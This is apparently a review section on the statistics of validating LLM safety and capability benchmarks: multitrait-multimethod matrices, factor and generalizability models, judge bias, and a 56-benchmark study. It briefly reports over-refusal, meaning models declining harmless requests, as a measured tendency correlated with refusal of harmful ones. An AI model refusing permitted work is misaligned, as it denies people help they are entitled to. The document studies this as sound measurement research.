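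Method-heavy scores can still be useful despite poor results. Each score here correlates 0.5 with its construct, and averaging the keyword, judge and human scores for one construct raises the correlation to about 0.71, because the three independent method effects partly cancel. Campbell and Fiske saw the matrix mainly as a guide to improving measurement, by showing which methods to replace and which concepts to define more sharply. They suggested checking three explanations when methods fail to agree at all: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the construct may not be a single thing.

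Campbell and Fiske pointed out that even when a measure passes, a researcher can distinguish its construct only from the others in the matrix, not from every possible alternative. Refusal, jailbreak resistance and harmlessness are all expected to be related, so a demanding design would add something that should be unrelated to them, such as reply length. Without that addition, the three safety scores could be cleanly separated and still all depend on reply length.

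### Two uses on language models

Researchers have applied parts of the design to language models, though neither of the two studies described here measures jailbreak safety. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave four models material on 75 well-known people and fictional characters, had the models play them, and measured six facets of personality, including assertiveness and creative imagination. Each model, in character, filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in set scenarios, and wrote free answers that a language-model judge rated. The scenario options had fixed scores, so they needed no judge. The correlations were calculated across the 75 personas, whereas a safety study would calculate them across target models.

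The team supplied the personas in five formats, from raw dialogue to an explicit statement of traits. Each of the 20 combinations of model and format allowed 18 tests (six facets times three pairs of methods), for a total of 360. In 99 percent of the tests, the two methods agreed significantly about the same facet. In 79 percent, that agreement was higher than the correlations between scores that shared neither facet nor method, and in 71 percent it was higher than the correlations between different facets measured by the same method. All three criteria held in 68 percent. The team did not test whether the pattern of correlations among facets was the same throughout.

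A study that checked only for agreement between methods would have reported almost complete success, but about three in ten of its successes would have failed a discriminant test. The failures were concentrated in particular facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three criteria every time, while for creative imagination the correlation between methods exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18 percent of tests. On that facet, the questionnaire and the scenarios correlated at 0.91 when the material stated the persona's traits, but at only 0.48 to 0.59 otherwise. Some of the pooled agreement therefore probably comes from models following an explicit description.

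A single model also produces all three scores for a persona, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out a response style common to all three. They used votes from an online community as an outside reference. The votes correlated on average 0.62 with the questionnaire, 0.57 with the scenarios and 0.52 with the free answers, while the three methods correlated 0.73 with one another. A shared response style could explain the difference, but so could the coarseness of the votes, which cover five broad personality domains instead of the six facets.

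Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared what models report about themselves with how they behave. The traits came from the models' answers to 240 statements about behaviour typical of chatbots. One trait, guardedness, covers caution and refusal of ambiguous requests. The 25 models also replied to 20 everyday prompts. Three language-model judges rated all 2,500 replies on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

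People and judges agreed moderately about the models, with an average correlation of 0.51. Self-reports correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings and 0.13 with the judges'. For guardedness, people's ratings correlated 0.63 with the judges' but −0.14 with self-reports. The questionnaire's internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every trait, but it fails the basic requirement that different methods agree. Even within self-reports, statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

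Contreras also counted refusal phrases in the replies, much like the keyword rule in the invented example. The counts correlated −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness. The prompts invited caution more than outright refusal, so the counts seem to have picked up polite deflections. A keyword rule would probably do better on plainly harmful requests. Still, the result shows that a method that works with one set of prompts may measure something else with another.

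The paper labels one of its tables a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but that table correlates the five traits with the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits. The two sets cover different constructs and were both measured by self-report questionnaires, so the table has no correlations between different methods of measuring the same construct. The comparison of self-reports, people and judges is closer to Campbell and Fiske's design.

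Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also draw on the design in *Coordinates of Capability*. They propose representing each reply as a point in space and treating rewording a prompt, translating it or adding a persona as the methods. The traits are a model's stability, its position relative to a reference, and the range of views it covers. A model is unstable if rewording a question moves its replies far.

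The proposal is useful as a list of things to vary, but Sakhawat and colleagues compute no correlation matrix and so provide no evidence that their three traits are distinct. Their grid also puts different metrics in different cells. In the stability row, the trait is the movement caused by a change of method, so the two cannot be separated. The design also depends on the program that turns text into points, which must place similar texts close together. The team therefore excludes code and arithmetic, where one character can change the result. Harmfulness may have the same problem, since a single wrong quantity can make a dangerous recipe useless.

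### Correlating over models or over replies

A researcher can correlate scores across models, with one number per metric for each model, or across individual replies. If a score is supposed to describe models, the correlations should be across models. Correlations across replies test the judges by showing whether two methods label the same text similarly.

The reply-level matrix for the three safety constructs would also have gaps. A reply to a plain request can be labeled for refusal but not for jailbreak resistance, which requires a reply to an attack prompt. Researchers could fill these gaps by sending each harmful goal twice, once plainly and once inside an attack, and using the goal, not the reply, as the unit of analysis.

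The correlation between human and judge ratings can be quite different for individual replies and for model averages. On the 300 replies that both people and judges rated, Contreras found correlations of 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. When the same ratings were averaged for each model, the correlations across the 25 models were 0.38 to 0.78. Averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings, so a judge can be good enough for ranking models and still be a poor filter for individual replies.

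Correlations across models are imprecise because panels are small. With 20 models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.28 to 0.84, and the interval around 0.42 runs from about −0.03 to 0.73. Even the construct-heavy metrics could easily fail some comparisons by chance, because each of the nine same-construct correlations must exceed eight others: four between scores that share only a method and four between scores that share neither method nor construct. The panel would need just over 60 models for the method-heavy correlation of 0.25 to differ significantly from zero. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and adds that related models from one developer make the effective sample smaller than the number of models.

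Using thousands of replies does not solve this, because replies from one model are not independent evidence about models in general. Both studies accounted for this dependence. Zhang and colleagues treated each persona as one sampling unit, no matter how many models and descriptions they tried it with. Contreras repeated the analysis with methods that allow for several ratings of the same model.

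The spread of scores across the panel matters as much as the number of models in it. Campbell and Fiske warned that a narrow range of scores lowers correlations, and that this is most misleading when some traits have a narrower range than others. Safety panels are prone to this problem. If nearly every model declines nearly every plain harmful request, as Stewart and colleagues found on three of the HELM Safety datasets, the refusal scores vary too little to correlate much with anything. Refusal would then seem distinct from jailbreak resistance simply because the models hardly differ in how often they refuse.

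### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of two procedures as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar procedures is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the procedures grow less alike. Agreement between two language-model judges with the same instructions is mostly evidence of reliability.

In the invented example, we can replace two of the method-heavy metrics' independent methods with two judges whose method effects correlate at 0.9. The correlation between the two methods' scores for the same construct then rises from 0.25 to 0.83. That is higher than the 0.74 correlation between different constructs scored by one judge, so the metrics now pass the comparison they failed before, even though they measure the constructs no better than they did.

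The correlation between *different* constructs scored by *different* judges also rises, from 0.10 to 0.68, which is a warning sign. The gap between this correlation and the one for the same construct scored by different judges stays at 0.15. Campbell and Fiske recommended relying on this gap when methods may overlap, since it reflects what is specific to the construct. The absolute values are hard to interpret by themselves, because a correlation of 0.68 could also mean that the constructs are closely related.

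Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61 percent of the systematic variance came from a general factor, 21.5 percent from the form of the questions and 11.5 percent from the subject. The general factor might have been practical experience with machines or, since all the questions were multiple choice, skill at that kind of test. They considered it uninterpretable without more varied methods and less closely related traits. A general factor in safety scores would be just as hard to interpret if every score came from similar judges.

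Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge with two others, and the aggregate correlations changed by only 0.019 on average. This makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks explain their results, but it is weak evidence against any bias that all three judges share. Contreras found a hint of such a bias. On responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Language models may have learned similar patterns of how a helpful assistant sounds, which could shape both their self-reports and their ratings of other models. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, uncorrected for testing several traits), so this explanation is still a possibility to test. If the shared bias is real, adding more language-model judges would not reveal it.

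Human raters make the invented design more varied, but all three of its methods still use the same prompts. If those prompts contain trigger words that some models have learned to decline, those models score higher under every method, which looks like agreement about the construct. To detect this, a researcher would have to treat the prompt set as one of the methods. Scoring format can also serve as the method, as in an adaptation of the multitrait-multimethod design to 56 benchmarks.

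Asking for several ratings at once creates another dependence. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, observers rated participants' popularity and expansiveness in a single task, and the two traits correlated at 0.84. When the measures came from two separate tasks that fellow participants completed, the correlation was 0.47. Psychologists call this spillover between ratings a *halo effect*, and language-model judges have it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that 12 judges' ratings of different qualities of student essays still correlated at 0.26 on average after an adjustment for real differences between the essays. The size of the effect depends on the adjustment. For the same human raters, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. A safety researcher can reduce the risk by having the judge rate refusal and harmfulness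 in separate calls.

A method in one study may be a construct in another. Campbell and Fiske gave the example of a tendency to agree with any statement, which most testers try to remove but some want to measure. Similarly, an apologetic tone is a nuisance in a refusal score, but a researcher who studies how chatbots treat users might want to measure it. The matrix separates constructs from methods as the researcher has labelled them, so the researcher needs to justify those labels.

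### Correcting for unreliable scores

Unequal noise can make a good metric look bad. Suppose the metrics are construct-heavy but the human ratings have a reliability of 0.30 instead of 0.80, perhaps because only a few people rated each model. The correlation between the judge and the human raters on the same construct falls from 0.64 to 0.39. The judge's scores for different constructs still correlate at 0.42, so its method seems to dominate its scores, even though the drop comes from noise in the human ratings.

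The standard correction reverses the classical formula for the effect of noise. Here it gives correlations of 0.80 for the same construct and 0.52 for different constructs, which restores the right order. A reliability of 0.30 is realistic, since Contreras estimated reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62 for people's ratings of the 25 models. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore have correlated with those ratings at no more than about 0.55 to 0.78. After correction, the correlation between self-reports and ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.71 for verbosity, but only moved from −0.14 to −0.18 for guardedness. Noise in the ratings can explain much of the poor result for verbosity but almost none of the poor result for guardedness.

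The correction does not remove method effects, because they count as reliable variance. In the method-heavy case, it raises the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method from 0.74 to 0.83, but raises the correlation for the same construct measured by different methods from 0.25 to only 0.28. Marsh et al. adjust for error in their version of the framework by using latent correlations, which are estimates of how the underlying variables correlate.

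The correction also depends on which reliability estimate goes into the formula. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that running a judge repeatedly with the same instructions captures only the randomness in how the model generates text, not the variation caused by rewording the instructions. A keyword rule has a reliability of 1 in this narrow sense, so the correction would leave its correlation with another keyword rule unchanged, however arbitrary the list of phrases was. Reliability also depends on which replies the judge scored, so a researcher who borrows a coefficient from a study with more varied replies will correct too little.

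### Scores tied by definition

Two scores sometimes correlate because of how they are defined. Suppose a benchmark sets a reply's harmfulness to zero whenever the model refuses. A model's average harmfulness is then the share of requests it answers multiplied by the average harmfulness of its answers. Two models whose answers are equally harmful on average will get different harmfulness scores if one refuses more often.

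The effect can be very large. In a hypothetical panel, models answer 40 percent of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across models. The harmfulness of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 across models, and is unrelated to how often they refuse. Refusal and overall harmlessness would still correlate at about 0.91. If all the models' answers were equally harmful, the correlation would be exactly 1.

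Changing the judge does not help, because each judge applies the same rule. The tie raises the correlations between different constructs whether or not they share a method, so it looks like a strong real relation between refusal and harmlessness. Campbell and Fiske described a milder form of the problem in a personality inventory that counted the same answer towards several scales. They advised writing more questions and using each for only one scale. Separate prompts for refusal and harmfulness would likewise stop chance errors on one prompt from affecting both scores. The tie would remain, though, because a model that refuses often would still get many zeros on the harmfulness prompts.

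The combined score is a sensible measure of how much harmful content a model gives out when people ask for it, but researchers cannot use it to show that refusal and harmlessness are one property, or that a refusal metric is valid because it predicts harmlessness. To test either claim, they have to rate harmlessness only in the replies that give an answer, as the invented design does.

That solution can favor a cautious model, whose answers may look harmless only because it answers just the mildest requests. Comparing models on the requests that all of them answered removes this advantage, but few such requests may remain if a large panel includes a very cautious model.

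## Statistical models that separate the construct from the method

Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix by eye can reveal a method effect but gives only a rough idea of its size. Kenny (2012), in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, notes that Campbell and Fiske's criteria set no standard for a good result and do not measure how much of the variance comes from constructs or methods. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the criteria came without significance tests.

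In one of Kenny's examples, managers, their supervisors and their subordinates all rated the managers on administration, feedback and consideration. Supervisors' and subordinates' ratings of feedback correlated at only 0.07, while subordinates' ratings of feedback and consideration correlated at 0.52. A halo effect probably influenced the subordinates' ratings, but these two correlations aren't enough to work out how much of each rating it explains.

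### Working back from the correlations

Factor models estimate such amounts from the whole matrix at once. They use the equation that generated the invented safety scores, but in reverse:

score = *c* × construct + *m* × method + error

The correlations are known, and the task is to find the construct loading *c* and the method loading *m*. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the usual assumption, which is that constructs, methods and errors are uncorrelated with one another. If all scores have the same loadings, two of them should then correlate at

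*r* = *c*²φ + *m*²ψ

where φ is the correlation between their constructs and ψ the correlation between their methods. Each equals 1 when the two scores share that construct or method.

The construct-heavy scores had correlations of 0.64 (same construct, different methods), 0.416 (different constructs, same method) and 0.256 (neither in common), before rounding. Assume for now that different methods are independent, so ψ is 0 between them. The calculation then takes four steps:

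1. Scores that share only a construct correlate at *c*², so *c*² = 0.64 and *c* = 0.8.
2. Scores with nothing in common correlate at *c*²φ, so φ = 0.256/0.64 = 0.4.
3. Sharing a method adds *m*², so *m*² = 0.416 − 0.256 = 0.16 and *m* = 0.4.
4. The remaining variance, 1 − 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.20, is error.

The same steps applied to the method-heavy scores (0.25, 0.74 and 0.10) give *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.8 and again φ = 0.4, so the factor model recovers the real correlation between the constructs even from poor metrics.

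### Why the most general model often fails

That success depends on the methods being independent, which is doubtful when they are all language-model judges. In the earlier case, the judges' method effects correlate at 0.9. A researcher who has method-heavy scores from three of these judges, wrongly assumes independence, and follows the same four steps gets a very different answer that fits the data just as well.

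| | True values | Values found by assuming independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Construct loading | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Method loading | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between constructs | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Correlation between methods | 0.90 | 0 |
| Same construct, different judges | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Different constructs, same judge | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Different constructs, different judges | 0.676 | 0.676 |

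The *correlated-methods model*, the most general of the common versions, also estimates the correlation between methods. In this example, it has four unknowns (*c*, *m*, φ and ψ) but only three different correlations to estimate them from, so infinitely many solutions fit. Rerunning the judges would not help, because both columns imply the same reliability, 0.89.

Kenny explains that the correlated-methods model has no unique solution when the loadings on each factor are exactly equal, or when two constructs cannot be told apart. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but they are often close enough that small sampling errors change the estimates a lot. The software may then fail to converge, or it may return impossible values such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Kenny cites a 1991 comparison by Marsh and Bailey in which 77 percent of solutions were improper. Brannick and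 Spector, in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reanalysed 18 published matrices and found estimation problems in all but one. Marsh and colleagues note that the model often fails even on data simulated to match it.

According to Kenny, the problems may ease with five or more constructs or methods. The invented safety design has three of each, which is the minimum.

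### What the simpler versions assume

The *correlated-errors model* leaves out method factors and lets the errors of scores that share a method correlate. It produced proper solutions 98 percent of the time in Marsh and Bailey's comparison. For the managers' ratings, it gives average construct loadings of 0.64 for administration, 0.61 for consideration and 0.42 for feedback, which confirms that feedback is the least well measured of the three. However, the model does not divide a score's variance into construct, method and error, and it assumes that different methods are unrelated.

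*Bias in the Correlated Uniqueness Model for MTMM Data* calls the assumption that methods are independent a theoretical weakness. Earlier simulations had found little bias even when methods were strongly correlated, but Conway, Lievens and colleagues suspected that the size of the method loadings also mattered. The invented scores fit that suspicion. When the judges' method effects correlate at 0.9, assuming independence raises the estimated correlation between constructs from 0.40 to 0.51 if the scores are construct-heavy, and to 0.82 if they are method-heavy. The assumption therefore biases the estimate most when the scores are already poor measures of the construct.

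Another option is to take one method as the reference. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) recommends this when methods are *structurally different*, meaning that one cannot stand in for another, as with human raters and a keyword rule. Judge instructions drawn at random from a pool of equivalent wordings would be *interchangeable* and would call for a model that gives them all the same loadings.

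In a reference model, the reference method has no method factor. If human raters are the reference, the refusal factor is refusal as people rate it, and the other methods' factors describe how their scores differ from people's ratings. The model therefore treats any bias the raters have as part of the construct. With the method-heavy scores, it would estimate the correlation between refusal and jailbreak resistance at 0.83, which is how highly people's ratings of the two correlate once error is removed. That estimate is correct for human ratings, but it is twice the correlation between the constructs.

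Fit statistics are a poor guide to which model is correct. Geiser and colleagues simulated data from structurally different methods and fitted models with a factor for every method. At least one method factor often became unstable, and the usual fit measures often did not show that the model was wrong. When a method factor collapses in this way, the supposedly general construct factor becomes specific to that method. In a safety study, a "refusal" factor could become a keyword-rule factor without any sign of this in the fit statistics.

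Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree about which statistical model is most appropriate. They propose measuring each combination of construct and method with several indicators, then testing Campbell and Fiske's criteria as formal hypotheses about the error-corrected correlations. This avoids dividing the scores into construct and method parts. They demonstrate the approach with 18,047 school students, more independent cases than any study of language models could have.

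### Splitting variance among models, prompts and judges

Factor models start from correlations among scores. *Generalizability theory*, an extension of classical test theory, starts from the individual ratings and estimates how much of their variance comes from each part of the procedure. If several judges rate every target model's reply to every prompt, the variance has these sources:

- **Target models:** some are safer than others, which is the difference the score is supposed to capture.
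- **Prompts and judges:** some prompts draw worse replies from every model, and some judges are harsher on every reply.
- **Model by prompt:** a model does unusually well or badly on particular prompts.
- **Model by judge:** a judge favours particular models.
- **Everything else:** this includes the interaction of prompts with judges, the three-way interaction, and random variation between runs.

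For ranking target models, only the sources that change their order count as error. With *V* for variance, *n* for the number of prompts or judges, and one run of each judge, the reliability of the ranking is

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × prompt)/*n*(prompts) + *V*(model × judge)/*n*(judges) + *V*(rest)/(*n*(prompts) × *n*(judges))]

where "rest" is the three-way interaction and run-to-run noise. If a decision depends on a fixed threshold, the harshness of the judges and the difficulty of the prompts count as error too.

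Adding prompts does not reduce the model-by-judge term, so reliability with a single judge cannot exceed *V*(model)/[*V*(model) + *V*(model × judge)]. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this ceiling on benchmarks of general reply quality, using 42 systems (14 models, each in three configurations) and nine judges that gave scores from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60. It rose to just under 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current judges, so a reliability figure means little unless the researcher says which judges it covers.

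The form of the question mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two replies, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply appeared first. These numbers may not carry over to safety scores, but the same algebra applies, so a safety benchmark with one judge has the same kind of limit.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a simulated example in which three language models rate 120 pieces of writing by learners of English. Each model rates every text five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Five runs of one model with one wording raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings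 raise it to 0.88.

In Kishore's example, the method also misses a bias that the simulated models share, which is that they reward longer texts more than the human raters do. Averaging all three models and four wordings gives a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings, but it doesn't remove the bias. Because all three models have it, the analysis counts it as a real difference between texts. Applying generalizability theory to the three correlated judges in the table above would produce the same error, treating 0.826 of the variance in their refusal scores as signal although the construct accounts for only 0.25.

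Researchers must also decide whether to treat their judges as a sample from a larger pool or as the only judges of interest. If Kishore's three models are the only judges of interest, their disagreements about particular texts no longer count as error, and reliability rises from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data. The higher figure supports only claims about how those three models judge the texts.

### A measured case from finance

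Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, applied this kind of analysis to real ratings. They gave language models from seven providers the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with analysts. Every model received the same instructions and scored each call on 13 measures, including sentiment, integrity and political risk.

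On average, only 34.4 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the providers agreed on. Another 33.4 percent came from some providers scoring consistently higher or lower than others. The remaining 32.2 percent came from providers' reactions to particular calls and from random noise. The design cannot separate these two sources because each provider scored each call once.

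The measures differed widely around these averages. Calls accounted for 74 percent of the variation in sentiment but 13 percent in integrity. The share was lowest, at 4 percent, for the number of specific items (such as names and dates) divided by the number of words, even though this measure seemed to leave little room for opinion. The models counted different numbers of items and badly misjudged the length of the text, giving word counts from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Substituting the true word count raised the average rank correlation between providers from 0.23 to 0.47. Judges may therefore carry out even precise instructions in different ways.

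Averaging all seven providers gave a mean reliability of 0.84 for rankings but only 0.72 for score levels. A safety team that averaged several judges might likewise rank target models reliably but still be unable to defend a fixed threshold. The finance percentages should not be applied to safety scores, because a call is a single text and a safety score averages many replies. Averaging over replies would reduce the random part of the disagreement but not a judge's general harshness.

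Sentiment was the best measure in the study, and the providers' scores for it correlated at 0.85 with each other. But their average correlated only 0.29 with a traditional measure that counts positive and negative words. Boustanifar and Mansouri do not treat the word count as the truth, and it may well be the worse measure. Still, the seven language models are similar methods, so their agreement is limited evidence that their scores are valid.

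The main analysis used inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Better models reduced the disagreement between providers but did not remove it. When the team rescored 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, agreement between the two providers rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the item-counting measure and from 0.68 to 0.73 on management clarity. Agreement on sentiment was already 0.91 and barely changed.

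### Adding model size

Language models have a property with no close human equivalent: their size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters, predicts much of their performance. An ordinary factor model ignores size, so a factor that looks like a general ability may largely reflect it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a *structured capabilities model* that includes size explicitly:

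capability = *w* × log(model size) + remainder

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The first line comes from *scaling laws*, which predict performance from model size. The second is an ordinary factor model, whose error term keeps the quirks of a single test out of the capability estimates. Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy tends to rise from the level of random guessing along an S-shaped curve as models grow.

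Kearns fitted several factor models to the results of 4,395 AI models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance and was clearly related to model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. However, transforming the scores without adding size already gave 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation was mostly responsible for splitting that factor.

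The evidence for the size term is mixed. Adding the term improved two standard indices that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. Kearns also tested predictions for tasks left out of the fitting. The structured model had a lower average error than a rival that combines scaling laws with principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

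The size term helps researchers estimate how much of the relation between two capabilities comes from both growing with size. The three largest factors still correlated with size, so a researcher who wants to exclude it has to look at what remains of the factors after accounting for size. In a simpler check, Kearns subtracted the fitted effect of size from each task score, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of the overlap, but well under half.

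Kearns tested no safety benchmarks, but the same approach could show whether refusal and jailbreak resistance remain related among models of equal size. The approach would be hard to apply to many commercial models because their developers do not publish parameter counts. Size is also an imperfect stand-in for capability, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

### Small panels of related models

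All these statistical methods need many independent cases. In a design with three constructs and three measurement methods, the correlated-methods model estimates 24 loadings and correlations from 36 observed correlations. A study of people can calculate each observed correlation from thousands of participants. A safety study may have only 20 or 30 target models, so adding more can change its estimates greatly, as happened with the apparent trade-off between two agent benchmarks.

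Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues that used 29 models and 34 tasks. Its main fit index was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. Having too few systems is also a problem for generalizability theory. Anand had 350,000 judgments but only 42 systems, and the uncertainty about the variance between systems was larger than the estimate itself. Measuring the differences between systems precisely requires more systems, because additional judgments only make the error terms more precise. *Item response theory*, which models each pass or fail separately, extracts more information from each reply but is limited by the same shortage of target models.

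A large panel can contain far fewer independent models than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns also reviews, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing those they considered redundant. Models from one developer often share training data and refusal training, and many open models are modified copies of another. A panel might have 30 models, five from each of six developers, and two safety scores that are actually unrelated. If models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each score, the correlation between the scores is about as uncertain as it would be with ten independent models.

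Researchers can account for the dependence among a developer's models by resampling whole developers. They draw six times at random from the six developers, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They include all of each chosen developer's models, recalculate the correlation or loading, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives an interval for the estimate. Resampling individual models would usually make the interval too narrow, because it would treat five related models as five independent pieces of evidence.

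Resampling by developer corrects the stated uncertainty but adds no information. Six developers allow only 462 different resamples, and an average resample contains four distinct developers, so the interval is unreliable. A complex factor model may also fail to produce a sensible solution in many resamples. With a panel this small, it is safer to compare the average correlations for Campbell and Fiske's four kinds of cell, using resampling for the intervals, than to estimate 24 quantities with a factor model.

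The choice of group also affects the interval. Resampling by developer treats companies as independent even when they build on the same open model or train on another company's outputs. Resampling by *model family*, a set of models with a common base, accounts for the shared base but not for practices that a developer applies to all its families. When the two groupings give different intervals, the wider one is more cautious.

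No form of resampling removes a bias that affects the whole panel. If every score comes from judges that favour apologetic replies, every resample contains the same bias. Resampling also does not make the panel representative. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population at all, because developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests and because the available models change so quickly.

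Resampling also cannot explain why two scores are related. Suppose the developers that train hardest for refusal also train their models to give short replies. Refusal and brevity will correlate across developers even if neither affects the other, and a narrow interval would only confirm that they correlate. Comparing models from the same developer is more informative because it holds much of the training style constant. If the correlation disappears within developers, differences in training style probably explain it, although with only a few models per developer, the correlation could also seem to disappear by chance.

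## Scoring format against concept: a study of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether safety benchmarks agree by concept or by method, scoring 53 models on 56 benchmarks of safety and capability. Benchmarks with the same scoring format often agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. If this result holds, it is a serious problem for scores that researchers justify by agreement. However, concepts and formats overlap in the study, so the result could have other explanations.

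### Models, benchmarks and labels

The panel has 53 models from 31 families, and 43 of the models are open. Desai and colleagues classed 17 of the 56 benchmarks as capability tests and 39 as safety tests. They assigned a concept to each benchmark themselves by taking a phrase from the paper that introduced it and grouping similar phrases, using HELM's categories where these existed. The safety concepts are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (recognising harmful text), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

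The team dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model barely outscored the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because the scores reflected whether a model followed the answer format. On bAbI, a test of simple questions about short texts, models were told to answer in a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route, and 47 models scored zero on those 52.

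For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of models. They then compared pairs that share a concept with pairs that do not, a comparison adapted from two of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling model families. The 31 families belong to only 15 developers, so resampling by developer might well give wider intervals.

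They also looked at single items on the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail results. Their item response model sets the probability that a target model passes an item at

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level on a factor and *b* is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the results and checked how well each version predicted them. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail. If a second factor hardly improves the AUC, the two benchmarks may as well be measuring one thing.

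### Agreement within and between concepts

Correlations between capability benchmarks with the same concept were, on average, 0.29 higher than those between safety benchmarks with the same concept. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. After the exclusions, safety detection has only three benchmarks and three correlations, while refusal has 45 correlations and bias has 28. The item results are consistent with this pattern, as a second factor raised the AUC by 0.032 for pairs within a safety concept and by 0.012 for pairs within a capability concept. The published intervals around these gains are extremely narrow, but they come from resampling items, so they don't show how the gains would change with other models.

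The labels are coarse, so weak agreement between benchmarks need not mean that they are bad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers dangerous knowledge, flattery of the user and answers to questions about advanced AI risk. Under "bias", one score penalises any gap between groups in predicted income, while another rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. Desai and colleagues say that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and that their method detects weak agreement but does not explain it.

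When both are scored so that higher is better, refusal and over-refusal correlate at −0.42 on average, so models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues' figure would be −0.89 on this scale. Part of that stronger correlation may come from their use of a single pipeline, although the panels differ too.

In the item analysis, adding a second factor improves the AUC by 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, more than for any other pair of concepts. This seems to show that the two are separate properties, but that reading would be wrong if a single general tendency to decline requests produced both scores.

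A model high on that tendency would pass the refusal items and fail the over-refusal items. A single θ that always raises the chance of a pass cannot represent this, so the two-factor version would fit better even if only one tendency existed. The team reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability benchmarks, but does not report doing the same for over-refusal.

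Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also agree more with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, but the average difference in the size of the correlations is only 0.04.

### The regression on format and concept

To compare format with concept, Desai and colleagues used the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They treated each pair of benchmarks as one observation and fitted

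correlation = constant + β(format) × same format + β(concept) × same concept,

where "same format" and "same concept" are 1 if the pair shares that feature and 0 if it does not. They coded format in two ways. The first distinguishes multiple choice, free responses that must match a reference answer, and free responses that a language model judges. The second only asks whether a language model is the judge.

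| Coding of format | Format coefficient | Concept coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| Language-model judge or not | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

If the variables are on their original scales, the first row means that sharing a format raises the expected correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, and sharing a concept raises it by 0.138. In the second row, sharing a concept adds nothing once the equation includes format.

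The p-values are less reliable than the coefficients. They come from a partial Mantel test, a method for pairwise data, in which pairs that share a benchmark are not independent. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) examined such tests on simulated geographic data in which nearby places resemble each other. The partial test's false positive rate was too high, reaching 25 to 40 percent instead of the intended 5 when the resemblance was strongest. The same problem may arise here because some benchmarks are also closely related, such as XSTest and its Singaporean counterpart, SGXSTest.

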